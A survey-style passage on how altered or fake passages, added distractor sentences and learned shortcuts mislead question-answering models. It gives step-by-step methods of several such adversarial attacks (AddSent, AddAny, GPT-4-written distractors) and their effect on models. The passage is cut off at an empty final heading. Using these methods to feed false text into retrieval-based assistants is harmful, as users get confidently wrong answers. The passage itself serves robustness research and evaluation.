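# How fake passages mislead reading-comprehension question-answering models

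## What does a reading-comprehension model do, and what is a fake passage?

A reading-comprehension model answers a question from a text supplied with it. Researchers use this task to measure how well a program handles language, and search engines and assistants use it to answer questions from documents. A fake passage is a fluent altered copy of a real passage that contradicts the original on some facts, such as a date, a winner or the outcome of a study. Because the model takes its answer from the text, a false text can lead it to a false answer. Researchers alter passages to find out how often this happens, using several methods that are easy to confuse.

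### One question, one passage, one span

Much of this research builds on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *SQuAD* (2016). They sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 highest-ranked pages of English Wikipedia and split them into paragraphs. Crowdworkers then wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted each answer in the text. The web form blocked copying and pasting to encourage workers to use their own words. The dataset contains 107,785 question-answer pairs. Every answer is a span, an unbroken run of words in the paragraph, and a task with this restriction is called extractive question answering.

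One SQuAD paragraph describes the Denver Broncos' win over the Carolina Panthers in Super Bowl 50, the championship game of the 2015 American professional football season. It includes the words "The game was played on February 7, 2016". The copy of SQuAD on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, lists about thirty questions on this paragraph, including "What day was the game played on?" The answer column for that question contains "February 7, 2016" and the number 334, the character position where those words begin in the paragraph.

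The reader is the model that takes the question and the passage and returns an answer. It has many candidates to choose from: a passage of 100 words contains 5,050 different spans. Most readers avoid scoring each span from scratch. As Manning explains in *Lecture 11* (2022), a set of slides for a Stanford course, it is enough to train two classifiers, one for the position where the answer starts and one for the position where it ends. Each classifier spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. The score of a span is then the product of two numbers:

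score(i, j) = P_start(i) × P_end(j), where the end j may not come before the start i.

Suppose the model gives "February" a start probability of 0.8 and "2016" an end probability of 0.9. The span "February 7, 2016" then scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and no other span in the passage can score higher. Training adjusts the model to give as much probability as possible to the true start and end of each SQuAD answer.

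The probabilities depend on how the words of the question relate to the words of the passage. BiDAF, a 2017 reader used in many later experiments, computes a similarity score between each passage word and each question word, then uses these scores to mix information from the question into each passage word. Without the step that links passage words to question words, its F1 score on SQuAD falls from 77.3 to 67.7, by Manning's figures. Newer readers start from BERT, a network already trained on a large body of text. It takes the question and the passage as one sequence and is trained further to mark the two endpoints.

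Nothing in this procedure checks whether the passage is true. In the original SQuAD, the passage always contains the correct answer, so a model trained on it gets no examples where the right response is to doubt the text. SQuAD 2.0 added questions that the passage doesn't answer. These teach a model to abstain when information is missing, which is a different skill from noticing that information is false.

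### From one passage to a whole collection

Outside a benchmark, the model isn't given the right paragraph, so a retriever searches a large collection and passes on the texts that seem most relevant. The pattern for such systems came from *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017), which introduced DrQA, a system that answers questions from the whole of Wikipedia. According to the textbook *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021), DrQA's retriever represents the question and each article by their words, giving more weight to words that are frequent in one article and rare elsewhere, and ranks the articles by their similarity to the question. The top five go to DrQA's reader, which proposes an answer span with a confidence score for each.

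Reading-comprehension models are much less accurate when the system has to retrieve the text, even if every page is true. According to *Training a Ranking Function for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2018), DrQA's reader gives exactly the reference answer to 69.5% of SQuAD questions when it receives the right paragraph and to 27.1% when the system has to find the text itself. Estimating the harm from fake passages therefore requires the same system's score on clean text for comparison.

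The DrQA experiments use the usual measure of a retriever, which counts a search as successful if the words of a correct answer appear in at least one of the top five pages. A page can pass that test while stating something false. A copy of a page with the date changed can also rank as high as the original, because the two share almost all their words.

Answers are also hard to compare across passages. If the reader normalises its probabilities within each passage, they add up to 1 even when the passage is unreliable. If a copy of the Super Bowl paragraph differs only in the date, the question matches both versions equally well, and the two dates have the same form and the same surrounding words. The reader's scores for the two dates are therefore likely to be similar, so small accidents of wording can decide which one it returns.

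### How researchers score an answer

Two scores recur throughout this literature. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Before comparing anything, the scoring program in Naver's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset* puts both answers into lower case and deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". It then computes precision, the share of the model's words that occur in the reference answer, and recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the model returned. F1 combines them:

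F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the reader answers the date question with "February 7", EM is 0. Both of its words are in the reference answer, so precision is 1. It has two of the three reference words, so recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. If the reader instead takes its answer from a fake passage and returns "December 7, 2015", EM is again 0. But "7" occurs in both dates, so precision and recall are each 1/3, and F1 is 0.33 even though the answer is wrong.

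EM thus gives a truncated true answer the same score as a false one. F1 distinguishes the two but can understate how often a model returns a false answer, which is a reason to look at both scores.

SQuAD makes EM less strict by collecting at least three answers per question for its development and test sets and counting the best match. People still fall short of 100%. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance at 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on the test set, and attributed most mismatches to longer or shorter versions of the same answer, such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Manning's slides give a later estimate of 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1, which the best models had passed by 2022. Some reference answers are also wrong. The Hugging Face copy lists "2015" as an answer to "What year was Super Bowl 50?", although the paragraph dates the game to February 2016. A difference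 of a few points between two systems can therefore mean little, but conclusions from experiments on altered text usually rest on much larger differences.

### Three tests, and what each counts as correct

Researchers have put altered text in front of readers in three arrangements. With the date question they look like this:

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
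| Added distractor | The real passage, plus a sentence such as "The Champ Bowl 40 match took place on March 9, 2014" | February 7, 2016 |
| Real and fake together | The real passage, and a copy that dates the game to December 7, 2015 | February 7, 2016 |
| Altered passage alone | Only the copy that dates the game to December 7, 2015 | Either date, depending on the researchers' aim |

**Added distractor.** A distractor sentence resembles the question but leaves the correct answer unchanged. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) is based on such sentences. Its best-known test, AddSent, appends one to the end of a SQuAD paragraph. The added sentence must not contradict the correct answer, and a person who reads the longer paragraph must still arrive at that answer. Because the paragraph still contains everything needed to answer correctly,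 a model that returns March 9, 2014 has confused one event with another, a mistake that careful reading would have prevented.

**Real and fake together.** In this setup, the passages contradict each other about the same event. For *CONTRAQA*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2021) created four fake versions of each of 10,026 SQuAD paragraphs, one by a crowdworker and three by a program that replaces phrases. One fake version of the Super Bowl paragraph changes the game's date to December 7, 2015 and its location to a stadium in Denver. They shuffled the real passage with the four fakes, ran the reader on each of the five separately, and took the span with the highest score as the answer. Only the answer from the real passage counted as correct.

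That rule is harder to justify than the rule for distractors. Nothing in the five texts shows which one is genuine, and Pan and colleagues grant that even a human would have to know the game already or search the web to reject the fakes. A model that answers December 7, 2015 may have read its passage perfectly. The test measures whether a system has another way to tell true text from false, such as facts it learned in training, an ability to detect implausible details, or a separate check on the source. Pan and colleagues also pair the real passage with unrelated paragraphs and compare the scores, to make sure that the contradiction causes the errors and not just the extra text.

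A fake passage can be harmless for a given question. If an editor changes the stadium but not the date, the copy still gives the right date. Pan and colleagues therefore count a fake passage as misleading evidence for a question only if it contains a fabricated answer to that question.

Contradictions of this kind also arise without an experimenter creating them. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) studies them in retrieved documents, for questions with a single factual answer. It defines documents as conflicting if a person or model, seeing one document at a time, answers the same question differently from any two of them. This definition is convenient because nobody has to decide in advance which document is right. Taken literally, though, it can also count a model's misreading as a conflict when the documents agree.

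**Altered passage alone.** In the third arrangement, the model does not see the true text. Longpre and colleagues built a widely used dataset of this type in 2021. According to *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024), they chose questions whose answer is a named entity, found the document that supports each answer, and replaced the answer in that document with a random entity. An extractive reader cannot give the original answer because it can only copy words from the passage. The test is informative for a language model that writes its answers freely, because the model may have memorised an answer in training that conflicts with the passage.

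Researchers disagree about whether a model should follow the passage or what it learned earlier when the two conflict. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, argue that a model should change its answer to fit the altered text, because the world keeps changing and a relevant passage should therefore take priority over what the model learned earlier. *Context-DPO* (2024) reflects the same view in its terms. Its benchmark, ConFiQA, supplies passages with false facts and labels an answer "faithful" if it follows the passage and "stubborn" if it does not.

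*Towards Context-Robust LLMs* (2025) sets nearly the opposite requirement. Under its instructions, the model should first check whether it can answer from its own knowledge, then state both views if the passage disagrees. By that standard, a model that repeats the altered date without comment has failed.

A percentage from this kind of test means little unless the reader knows which answer counts as correct, because that choice can reverse a conclusion. For example, a model might receive 100 altered passages and return the altered answer 80 times, the original answer 15 times and something else 5 times. It would score 80% on faithfulness to the text and 15% on resistance to false text. If a new training method changed the counts to 60 and 35, one research group would report a 20-point loss in faithfulness and another would report a 20-point gain in resistance, from the same outputs.

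It also matters whether the model has memorised the correct answer. Shaier and colleagues separate the questions a model answers correctly without a passage from those it does not. Without a correct memory for the passage to override, the model can't reasonably be expected to do more than follow the text.

A system that answers from web pages can land in any of these situations, and its users cannot see which. Many such systems now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes its answer from documents supplied by a retriever. Pan and colleagues point out that earlier research mostly used Wikipedia as the collection and assumed that its pages were sound. The open web also contains honest mistakes, deliberate falsehoods and machine-written text that costs almost nothing to produce. If the retriever brings back a true page along with a false one, the system has to resolve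 the contradiction. If it brings back only the false page, the only remaining safeguard is the model's memory. That safeguard is unreliable because, when a page describes an event that took place after training, the page may be right and the memory out of date. A user who asks when the game took place wants the true date, so an answer that is faithful to a false page doesn't help them.

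## Can one added sentence mislead a reader?

A distractor sentence leaves the true passage intact, so a wrong answer can't be blamed on a false source. In 2017, Jia and Liang found that adding one such sentence cut the average F1 of sixteen published reading-comprehension models from 75.4 to 36.4. Those models are long obsolete, but some of the most damaging distractors for large language models still come from the same method of trying several additions on a model and keeping the one that misleads it.

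### Accuracy under attack

Jia and Liang start from ordinary accuracy. For a reader f and a test set of passages p, questions q and correct answers a, it is an average F1 score:

Acc(f) = average of F1(f(p, q), a) over the test set.

They then add an adversary A, a procedure that takes an example, and in some versions the reader too, and returns an altered example (p′, q′, a′). Adversarial accuracy is the same average on the altered examples:

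Adv(f) = average of F1(f(p′, q′), a′) over the test set, where (p′, q′, a′) = A(p, q, a, f).

The adversary A takes the reader f as an input, so it can choose a different alteration for each reader. The score therefore measures how often a reader answers correctly when the adversary is searching for its weaknesses.

An altered example must be valid, meaning that people would still give a′ as the answer. Otherwise, a reader could lose points for a correct answer. The example must also be close to the original so that the adversary can't substitute a harder question.

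A program can alter a photograph's pixels imperceptibly without changing what the photograph shows, but changing one word often changes what a sentence means. Jia and Liang avoided this problem by adding a new sentence to the paragraph and leaving the existing text and the question unchanged. They put the new sentence at the end because a sentence in the middle might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, and readers expect the first sentence to state the topic.

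### How AddSent builds a sentence

AddSent turns the question into a distracting sentence. For example, it converts the SQuAD question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" as follows.

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and replaces names and numbers with a nearby word in GloVe, a map of the vocabulary that places words with similar uses close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If the program finds nothing to change, it returns the original example.
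2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the true one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and assigned one fake answer to each. The true answer here is a proper noun that the software did not recognise as a named entity, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. About fifty hand-written grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
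4. Five crowdworkers independently correct the sentence, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer. AddSent then runs the reader on each surviving version and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If no version survives, the example stays as it was.

The first step keeps the original answer correct, because a claim about NBC's foreign distribution does not affect the answer to a question about ABC's domestic distribution. The average includes examples that received no added sentence, so the reported losses slightly understate the effect on paragraphs that did receive one.

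### Four adversaries and the access they need

AddSent needs the reader's answers to only a few paragraphs, while AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random and so needs nothing from the reader. Of the four methods, AddOneSent is most like editing a web page without knowing which system will read it.

AddAny searches for a sequence of ten words, not necessarily grammatical, that lowers the reader's F1. It starts with ten random common words and visits the ten positions in random order. At each position it tries twenty random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that most reduces the expected F1. If the reader gives probability 0.7 to the correct answer and 0.3 to an answer that shares no words with it, the expected F1 is 0.7. The search needs these probabilities because changing a single word often leaves the reader's top answer unchanged, so the answer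 alone would not show which word to keep. The search stops once the top answer has an F1 of 0. AddCommon works the same way but tries only common words.

Jia and Liang ran all four on the single and ensemble versions of two readers, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. An ensemble combines several trained copies of a model.

| Adversary | What it adds | What it needs from the reader | Average F1 of the four readers |
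|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | A random approved sentence | Nothing | 43.4 |
| AddSent | The most damaging approved sentence | Its answer to each version | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Answer probabilities over many queries | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Ten common words or question words | Answer probabilities over many queries | 6.7 |

Much of AddAny's effect, apparently the most serious at an F1 of 6.7, depends on the particular model. Word sequences built against the single BiDAF model reduced its F1 to 4.8, but the single Match-LSTM model still scored 58.4 on them. AddSent's grammatical sentences carried over much better, exposing a weakness that the models shared. Sentences chosen against BiDAF reduced Match-LSTM to 32.7, not far above the 27.3 it scored on sentences chosen against Match-LSTM itself.

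### Sixteen readers and three groups of people

The main experiment used 1,000 random questions from SQuAD's development set. Jia and Liang designed the adversaries on four BiDAF and Match-LSTM systems, then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve more published models to check that the effect was not specific to those two designs. Every model's score fell sharply. Under AddOneSent, which does not choose the added sentence to fool a particular model, the sixteen models averaged 46.6.

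A high score on clean text gave little protection against AddSent. The BiDAF ensemble fell from 80.0 to 34.2, ending below the Dynamic Chunk Reader, which fell from 69.3 to 37.8. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader did best, at 46.2 and 46.6. Jia and Liang hypothesize that a layer connecting distant parts of the paragraph helped the model gather evidence for the true answer.

These figures would mean little if the added sentences also fooled people. Three crowdworkers answered each question by copying words from the paragraph, and the majority answer counted. They scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent.

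The AddSent figure overstates how much the added sentence misleads people. AddSent takes the worst answer across up to five versions of a paragraph, and a different group of workers may make mistakes unrelated to the added sentence on each version. Suppose that every group makes a careless mistake on 5% of questions. The chance of at least one mistake in five attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, even if all five paragraphs are identical. A trained reader normally gives the same answer to the same text, so it avoids these random mistakes. AddOneSent is the fair comparison because it shows each question with only one version. On AddOneSent, people lost 3.4 points and the sixteen readers lost an average of 28.8.

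### Where the wrong answers came from

To isolate the effect of the added sentence, Jia and Liang examined questions that a model had answered exactly right on the original paragraph and wrong on the altered one. In 96.6% of these failures, the model took its answer from the added sentence. People did so in 27.3% of their failures, so most human failures were ordinary mistakes.

In 5.0% of its failures, the single BiDAF model returned more than 29 words, longer than any correct answer in the development set. BiDAF picks the start and end of an answer separately, and in these cases the end had moved to the added sentence while the start stayed where it was.

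Jia and Liang also read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures. The added sentence changed a name in 75 cases, used an antonym in 33 and changed a number or date in 17, and some sentences made more than one of these changes. Only one sentence could pass as an answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Another question asked how Kenya curbs corruption, and the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption". The model answered "corruption", although the sentence gives no method.

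Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability. An overstable model fails to change its judgement when a small edit changes the meaning of the text. They illustrate it with a question about the city Tesla moved to in 1880. The sentence "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" names a different person and year, but an overstable model treats it as if it were about Tesla. Image classifiers are known for the opposite fault, oversensitivity, in which an edit that preserves the meaning changes the output.

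Two patterns in the results fit this account. The BiDAF ensemble did better on short questions. Of the questions on which it stayed correct, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, against 11.8% of those on which it failed. AddSent may change only one or two words, so a distractor built from a long question still shares most of its words, while one built from a short question may share almost none. The ensemble also did better when the question shared an exact phrase with the original paragraph. The two had a run of four words in common in 41.5% of the successes, compared with 21.0% of the failures. A long exact match in a true sentence can outweigh many scattered matches in a distractor.

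Both patterns suggest that the readers found answers largely by matching words. These patterns are correlations, however, and controlled experiments on shortcuts give a firmer test. Overstability also does not explain AddCommon's result. Adding ten common words in no grammatical order lowered the four readers' scores by almost 30 points, even though the words were not deliberately taken from the question. That looks more like oversensitivity.

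### Later readers on the same sentences

Models with more pretraining recovered most of this loss. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) reports F1 scores for BERT-base of 65.7 on AddSent and 74.3 on AddOneSent. DeBERTa-large, a larger and newer model of the same family, scored 86.5 and 89.1 with ordinary training. Its AddOneSent score is almost equal to the 89.2 that people scored in 2017. The AddSent scores are less comparable with the original ones because a released set of altered passages is easier than sentences newly chosen to mislead each model.

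An added sentence can still mislead small models. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, tested two sizes of ELECTRA, another pretrained network. The version with 14 million parameters fell from 78.2 EM on SQuAD to 54.0 on AddSent, and the version with 110 million fell from 85.5 to 68.9. They attribute only 20.7% of the smaller model's errors to the distractor, far below Jia and Liang's 96.6%, but the two percentages cover different sets of errors. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh count every error on the altered passages, including the 30.6% that were partly right, such as "Broncos" for "Denver Broncos". Training on AddSent sentences raises scores on altered passages considerably, though Jia and Liang found that the gain nearly vanished when they moved the added sentence and changed the fake answers.

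The first widely used language models that answer in free text lacked DeBERTa's resistance. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) applied AddSentDiverse, a variant of AddSent, to more than 9,000 SQuAD examples. With three worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 fell from an F1 of 89.6 to 68.0, and gpt-3.5-turbo fell from 80.7 to 58.0. Rewording the question by translating it into another language and back lowered text-davinci-003's score by only 7.5 points.

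### Distractors written by language models

AddSent's sentences are often absurd, and a capable model might reject one about Central Park's television divisions. A language model can write a more plausible distractor. In *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023) used GPT-4 as the editor and text-davinci-003, which they call GPT-3.5, as the target.

GPT-4 first wrote a sentence that answers a question similar to the real one but different in one major respect. It then wrote longer versions, and the program tried each at the beginning and at the end of the passage. Next, GPT-4 inserted words between the true answer and the nearest word that also occurs in the question. Finally, it rewrote the text around the true answer to share fewer words with the question. For most steps, GPT-4 produced several candidates, and the program kept the one that most misled GPT-3.5, based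 on whether the answer was right and how confident the model was. People then removed passages whose meaning the edits had damaged, leaving 247 from SQuAD and 243 from NewsQA, a dataset of questions on news articles.

On the SQuAD passages, GPT-3.5's F1 fell from 80.5 to 44.0. Google's PaLM 2 fell from 91.5 to 76.7, and GPT-4 fell from 87.4 to 69.8 on passages it had edited itself. GPT-3.5 lost the most partly because the program chose edits by their effect on GPT-3.5, as AddSent does with its target model. The drops for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 measure how well those edits transfer to other models.

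GPT-4's 17.6-point loss overstates the effect of one misleading sentence. In a control experiment, Levy and colleagues had GPT-4 extend the passage without regard to the question and rephrase the sentence containing the answer. These untargeted edits lowered GPT-4's F1 to 79.2, accounting for nearly half of the loss. Levy and colleagues also report that wrong answers came from the distractor in 16.7% "of the samples". The distractor explains most of GPT-4's failures if "samples" means all the edited passages, but a sixth of them if it means only the failures.

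Work on newer models suggests that how a distractor is chosen now matters more than whether one is present. *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added irrelevant but coherent text to multiple-choice questions, which have no passage to read. When a language model wrote the addition from a single prompt, the average accuracy of seven models fell from 84.3% to 77.4%. Lengthening the question without changing its meaning lowered the average slightly more, to 75.7%. A search that tested many additions on the target model and built on the most harmful ones lowered it to 32.3%. GPT-4o fell from 94.0% to 85.0% with the single prompt and to 39.0% with the search. *Adaptive Distraction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, concludes that distractions from fixed templates have limited effect on current models.

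The figures from the search describe a worst case. The search looks for additions on which the model fails in every sampled attempt, so these figures don't show how often a model would fail on text that nobody optimised against it.

Ordinary distractors can still do great harm when the task requires several facts. In a 2026 benchmark, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, gave models questions from MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, with and without whole passages that resemble the relevant ones but don't help. The score is the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Three models released in 2025 responded very differently:

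| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Similar-looking passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |

Resemblance to the topic accounts for almost all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's losses. For DeepSeek-R1, unrelated documents were nearly as harmful as related ones, so extra text of any kind may have been the main problem. Gemini's collapse was also limited to certain datasets. On SealQA, another test with built-in misleading passages, it lost only 1.6 points.

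A few misleading passages can cause much of the harm in a long input. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) kept the true passage in place and varied the share of misleading passages around it, after filtering out any that contained the answer. Across models and datasets, the first 10% of misleading passages caused a disproportionate part of the total drop in performance.

Some newer models lose little accuracy when distractors are added to a related task. *QMFOL* (2026) added irrelevant rules to logic puzzles, with 576 puzzles at each level. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99.7% with no extra rules and 98.8% with twenty, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 85.9% to 76.6%. Puzzles made of explicit rules are only a rough guide to how models handle prose, but these results show that distractors don't always cause a large drop in accuracy.

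### Edits made without intent to mislead

Text written by adversaries may never occur in practice. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) instead used real edits by Wikipedia's volunteers, replacing benchmark passages with later versions from the encyclopedia's revision history. They kept a passage only if the reference answers to at least one of its questions still appeared in the new text. The edits include corrected prose, added detail and vandalism.

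The edits had little effect on sixteen models of the BERT family, whose F1 fell by at most 1.0% of its original value on SQuAD 1.1 and 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. The kind of edit did not distinguish the passages that caused errors from the harmless ones, and vandalism sometimes helped a model answer correctly. The location of the edit mattered more. Among answerable questions, editors had left the sentence containing the answer untouched in 71.5% of the cases where every model stayed correct, but in only 34.5% of those where a model went wrong.

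Wu and colleagues then built a harder set of 234 SQuAD 1.1 questions from these readers' failures and tested larger models on it. The share of responses containing a reference answer fell from 93.2% on the original passages to 85.9% on the edited ones for GPT-4o, and from 82.1% to 68.4% for Google's Gemma 7B. Because the questions were selected using other models' errors, these drops show that failures carry over between models, but they don't measure how common the failures are.

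Not all of the failures are the models' fault. Human annotators checked 210 edited SQuAD 2.0 passages on which at least one model had failed, and judged that people could still find the correct answer in only 86% of them. If the harder set has a similar share of passages that people can't answer from, those passages could account for much of GPT-4o's 7-point loss.

Natural edits lowered scores more on DROP, a benchmark that requires counting and arithmetic over a passage, than on the multi-step questions of HotpotQA. Thirteen open models lost an average of 22.2% of their original score on DROP and 4.7% on HotpotQA. Part of the loss on DROP may come from the filter, which checks that the old answer still appears in the edited text. That check works when a model copies its answer from the passage, but when an editor corrects a figure, the right answer to a calculation can change while the old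 one still appears in the text.

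## Which shortcuts do readers learn from benchmarks?

The readers that Jia and Liang misled seemed to find answers by matching words rather than by understanding the text. This kind of shortcut relies on surface cues that predict the answers in a dataset, so a model can skip the reading that the task is meant to test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts more broadly as decision rules that score well on a benchmark but fail under harder conditions. Benchmarks rarely expose these rules because the test questions usually come from the same source as the training questions and share their patterns.

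### Three rules that can replace reading

Research on extractive question answering has focused on three shortcuts. With word matching, the model takes the answer from the sentence that shares the most words with the question. With type matching, it looks for the kind of thing the question calls for, such as a person for "who" or a date for "when". With answer position, it takes the answer from a fixed place, usually the first sentence. The table applies each shortcut to an example about an invented bridge.

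| Shortcut | Question | Passage where it works | Passage where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | Who designed the harbour bridge? | Ana Ruiz designed the harbour bridge. Tom Hale paid for it. | Tom Hale designed the harbour bridge café. Ana Ruiz drew the plans for the crossing itself. |
| Type matching | When did the harbour bridge open? | The harbour bridge opened in 1931. Ana Ruiz designed it. | Builders started the harbour bridge in 1927. Cars first crossed it in 1931. |
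| Answer position | When did the harbour bridge open? | The harbour bridge opened in 1931. Repairs followed in 1950. | Ana Ruiz drew the plans in 1925. The harbour bridge opened in 1931. |

In the passages where the rules fail, word matching returns Tom Hale, answer position returns 1925, and type matching can't distinguish between 1927 and 1931. But the rules often agree. In the passage where type matching works, all three return 1931, so a correct answer there doesn't show how a model found it.

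### How far the rules go on SQuAD

In SQuAD, matching words with the question is often enough to find the sentence that contains the answer. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues found in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018) that 76.3% of its development questions have their answer in the sentence most similar to the question, although the average paragraph has about five sentences. BiDAF's F1 was 80.6 on these questions and 66.4 on the others.

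They also gave BiDAF only the opening words of each question. Its F1 was 25.0 with the first two words (such as "When did"), 44.6 with the first four, and 77.2 with the whole question. By these tests, 15.7% of the questions were hard, and BiDAF scored 45.2 on them. Part of that drop comes from how the hard questions were selected, which depended partly on BiDAF's failures on shortened questions.

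A program can get part of a benchmark score without any training. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) wrote one that returns the first person in the passage for "who" questions, the first date for "when" questions and the first location for "where" questions. It reached an F1 of 30.0 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 75.6 for a trained BERT.

These figures measure how often a shortcut would work, not how often a model uses it. The sentence that best matches a question is usually a sensible place to look for the answer, and a careful reader would also find questions easier when the answer is there. To show that a model depends on a shortcut, researchers must control what it is trained on.

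### Paired questions with and without a shortcut

In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021), Lai, Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from SQuAD in which each question has a shortcut version and a challenging version, which requires the model to recognise the same meaning in different words.

The first dataset, QWM-Para, tests type matching with 7,072 pairs, each containing a challenging version and a shortcut version. A program rewords each question by translating it from English into German, then Chinese, then back into English. It keeps the result only if the question shares at most a quarter of its content words with the answer sentence. The challenging version has the full passage, while the shortcut version leaves out sentences that contain other candidate answers of the right type. For the question "When did Luther graduate?", the full passage mentions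 1501, when Luther entered university, and 1506, when he received his master's degree, but the shortened passage mentions only 1506.

The second dataset, SpM-Para, has 8,514 pairs and tests word matching. It starts from questions that share at least three quarters of their content words with the answer sentence. In the challenging version, a paraphrase replaces the answer sentence. The shortcut version includes both sentences, so a model can use either the paraphrase or the matching words in the original.

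The labels are mostly accurate. Lai and colleagues checked 80 questions by hand and could answer 76. Of the 36 answerable questions in the challenging group, 30 required the paraphrase.

They then trained BiDAF and BERT on mixtures containing 0% to 90% shortcut questions. On the challenging test questions in QWM-Para, BiDAF's F1 fell from 69 with no shortcut questions in training to 55 with 90%. Its score on shortcut questions stayed fairly steady. BERT scored higher overall but declined in the same way. On the Luther question, BiDAF stopped matching receiving a degree with graduating once shortcut questions exceeded 70% of its training data.

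Shortcut questions were also quicker to learn. BERT needed 250 training steps to reach an F1 of 90 on the shortcut half of QWM-Para and 350 steps on the challenging half. When Lai and colleagues masked part of BERT's last layer, it needed 96 of the layer's units to reach 91 on shortcut questions and 384 on challenging ones.

In mixed training, scores on shortcut questions again rose rapidly at first while scores on challenging questions lagged. When 10% of the training questions were shortcut questions, the gap between BiDAF's two scores peaked at 27 points and then narrowed to 24. At 90%, its shortcut score settled at about 85 while its challenging score hardly moved for the next 800 steps. Lai and colleagues suggest that training changes a model in whichever direction reduces its errors fastest. Once the model can answer nine questions in ten with a shortcut, learning to recognise paraphrases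 reduces its total error only slightly.

That explanation is plausible, but some of the 14-point loss may instead come from having too few challenging questions to train on. The training set is fixed at 6,306 questions, so a mixture with 90% shortcut questions contains only about 630 challenging ones. Training on those 630 alone would show how much harm the shortcut questions add. A passage with a single date is also easier for any reader, so faster learning doesn't by itself prove that the model adopted a shortcut.

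### Which shortcut wins when all of them work

Real training data usually allow several shortcuts at once. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa only on examples that all three shortcuts solve. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pretrained differently. They then tested the models on questions where only one shortcut works. A model that has learned mainly to look in the first sentence should do best on questions where only that shortcut gives the answer.

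Throughout training, both models relied more on answer position than on word matching or type matching. This was true on SQuAD and on Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. The models still learned a mixture of shortcuts, since they did better on questions that word matching or type matching could solve than on questions that no shortcut could solve.

To put a number on how easily a model learns each shortcut, Shinoda and colleagues trained new models on examples where only that shortcut works and calculated a description length:

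L = sum of −log₂ p(correct answer) over the examples,

where p comes from a model trained only on earlier portions of the data. A model that learns quickly soon gives high probabilities to the correct answers, so its total is small. The results, in thousands of bits, were:

| Model and dataset | Answer position | Word matching | Type matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SQuAD | 4.65 | 4.94 | 5.75 |
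| RoBERTa, SQuAD | 4.22 | 3.73 | 4.52 |
| BERT, Natural Questions | 6.28 | 12.24 | 11.76 |
| RoBERTa, Natural Questions | 5.37 | 9.08 | 8.83 |

Totals are comparable only within a dataset, because the two datasets differ in size. Position was the easiest shortcut to learn in three of the four rows. The exception was RoBERTa on SQuAD, where word matching was easier, so the order depends partly on the model.

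Shinoda and colleagues also trained BERT on sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions with different shares of counterexamples, which are questions where a given shortcut fails. For answer position, BERT scored equally well on questions where the shortcut worked and where it failed when 70% of the training questions were counterexamples. For word matching and type matching, BERT scored higher at almost every proportion on questions where the shortcut worked. They conclude that adding counterexamples isn't enough to remove these two shortcuts. But some of the remaining gap may not come from shortcuts, since questions with one candidate answer or a closely matching sentence are easier to begin with.

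Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, counted 28,263 first-sentence answers among the 87,599 in the full SQuAD training set. About 68% are therefore elsewhere, which is close to the 70% balance for position. BERT trained on the full set scored 88.7 on questions with first-sentence answers and 88.6 on the rest. After training only on first-sentence answers, it scored 85.8 and 12.1. Its overall F1 was then 37.5, compared with 85.1 after training on the same number of randomly chosen examples. BERT readily learns the position shortcut from skewed data but doesn't appear to learn it from ordinary SQuAD.

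### Audits that remove part of the input

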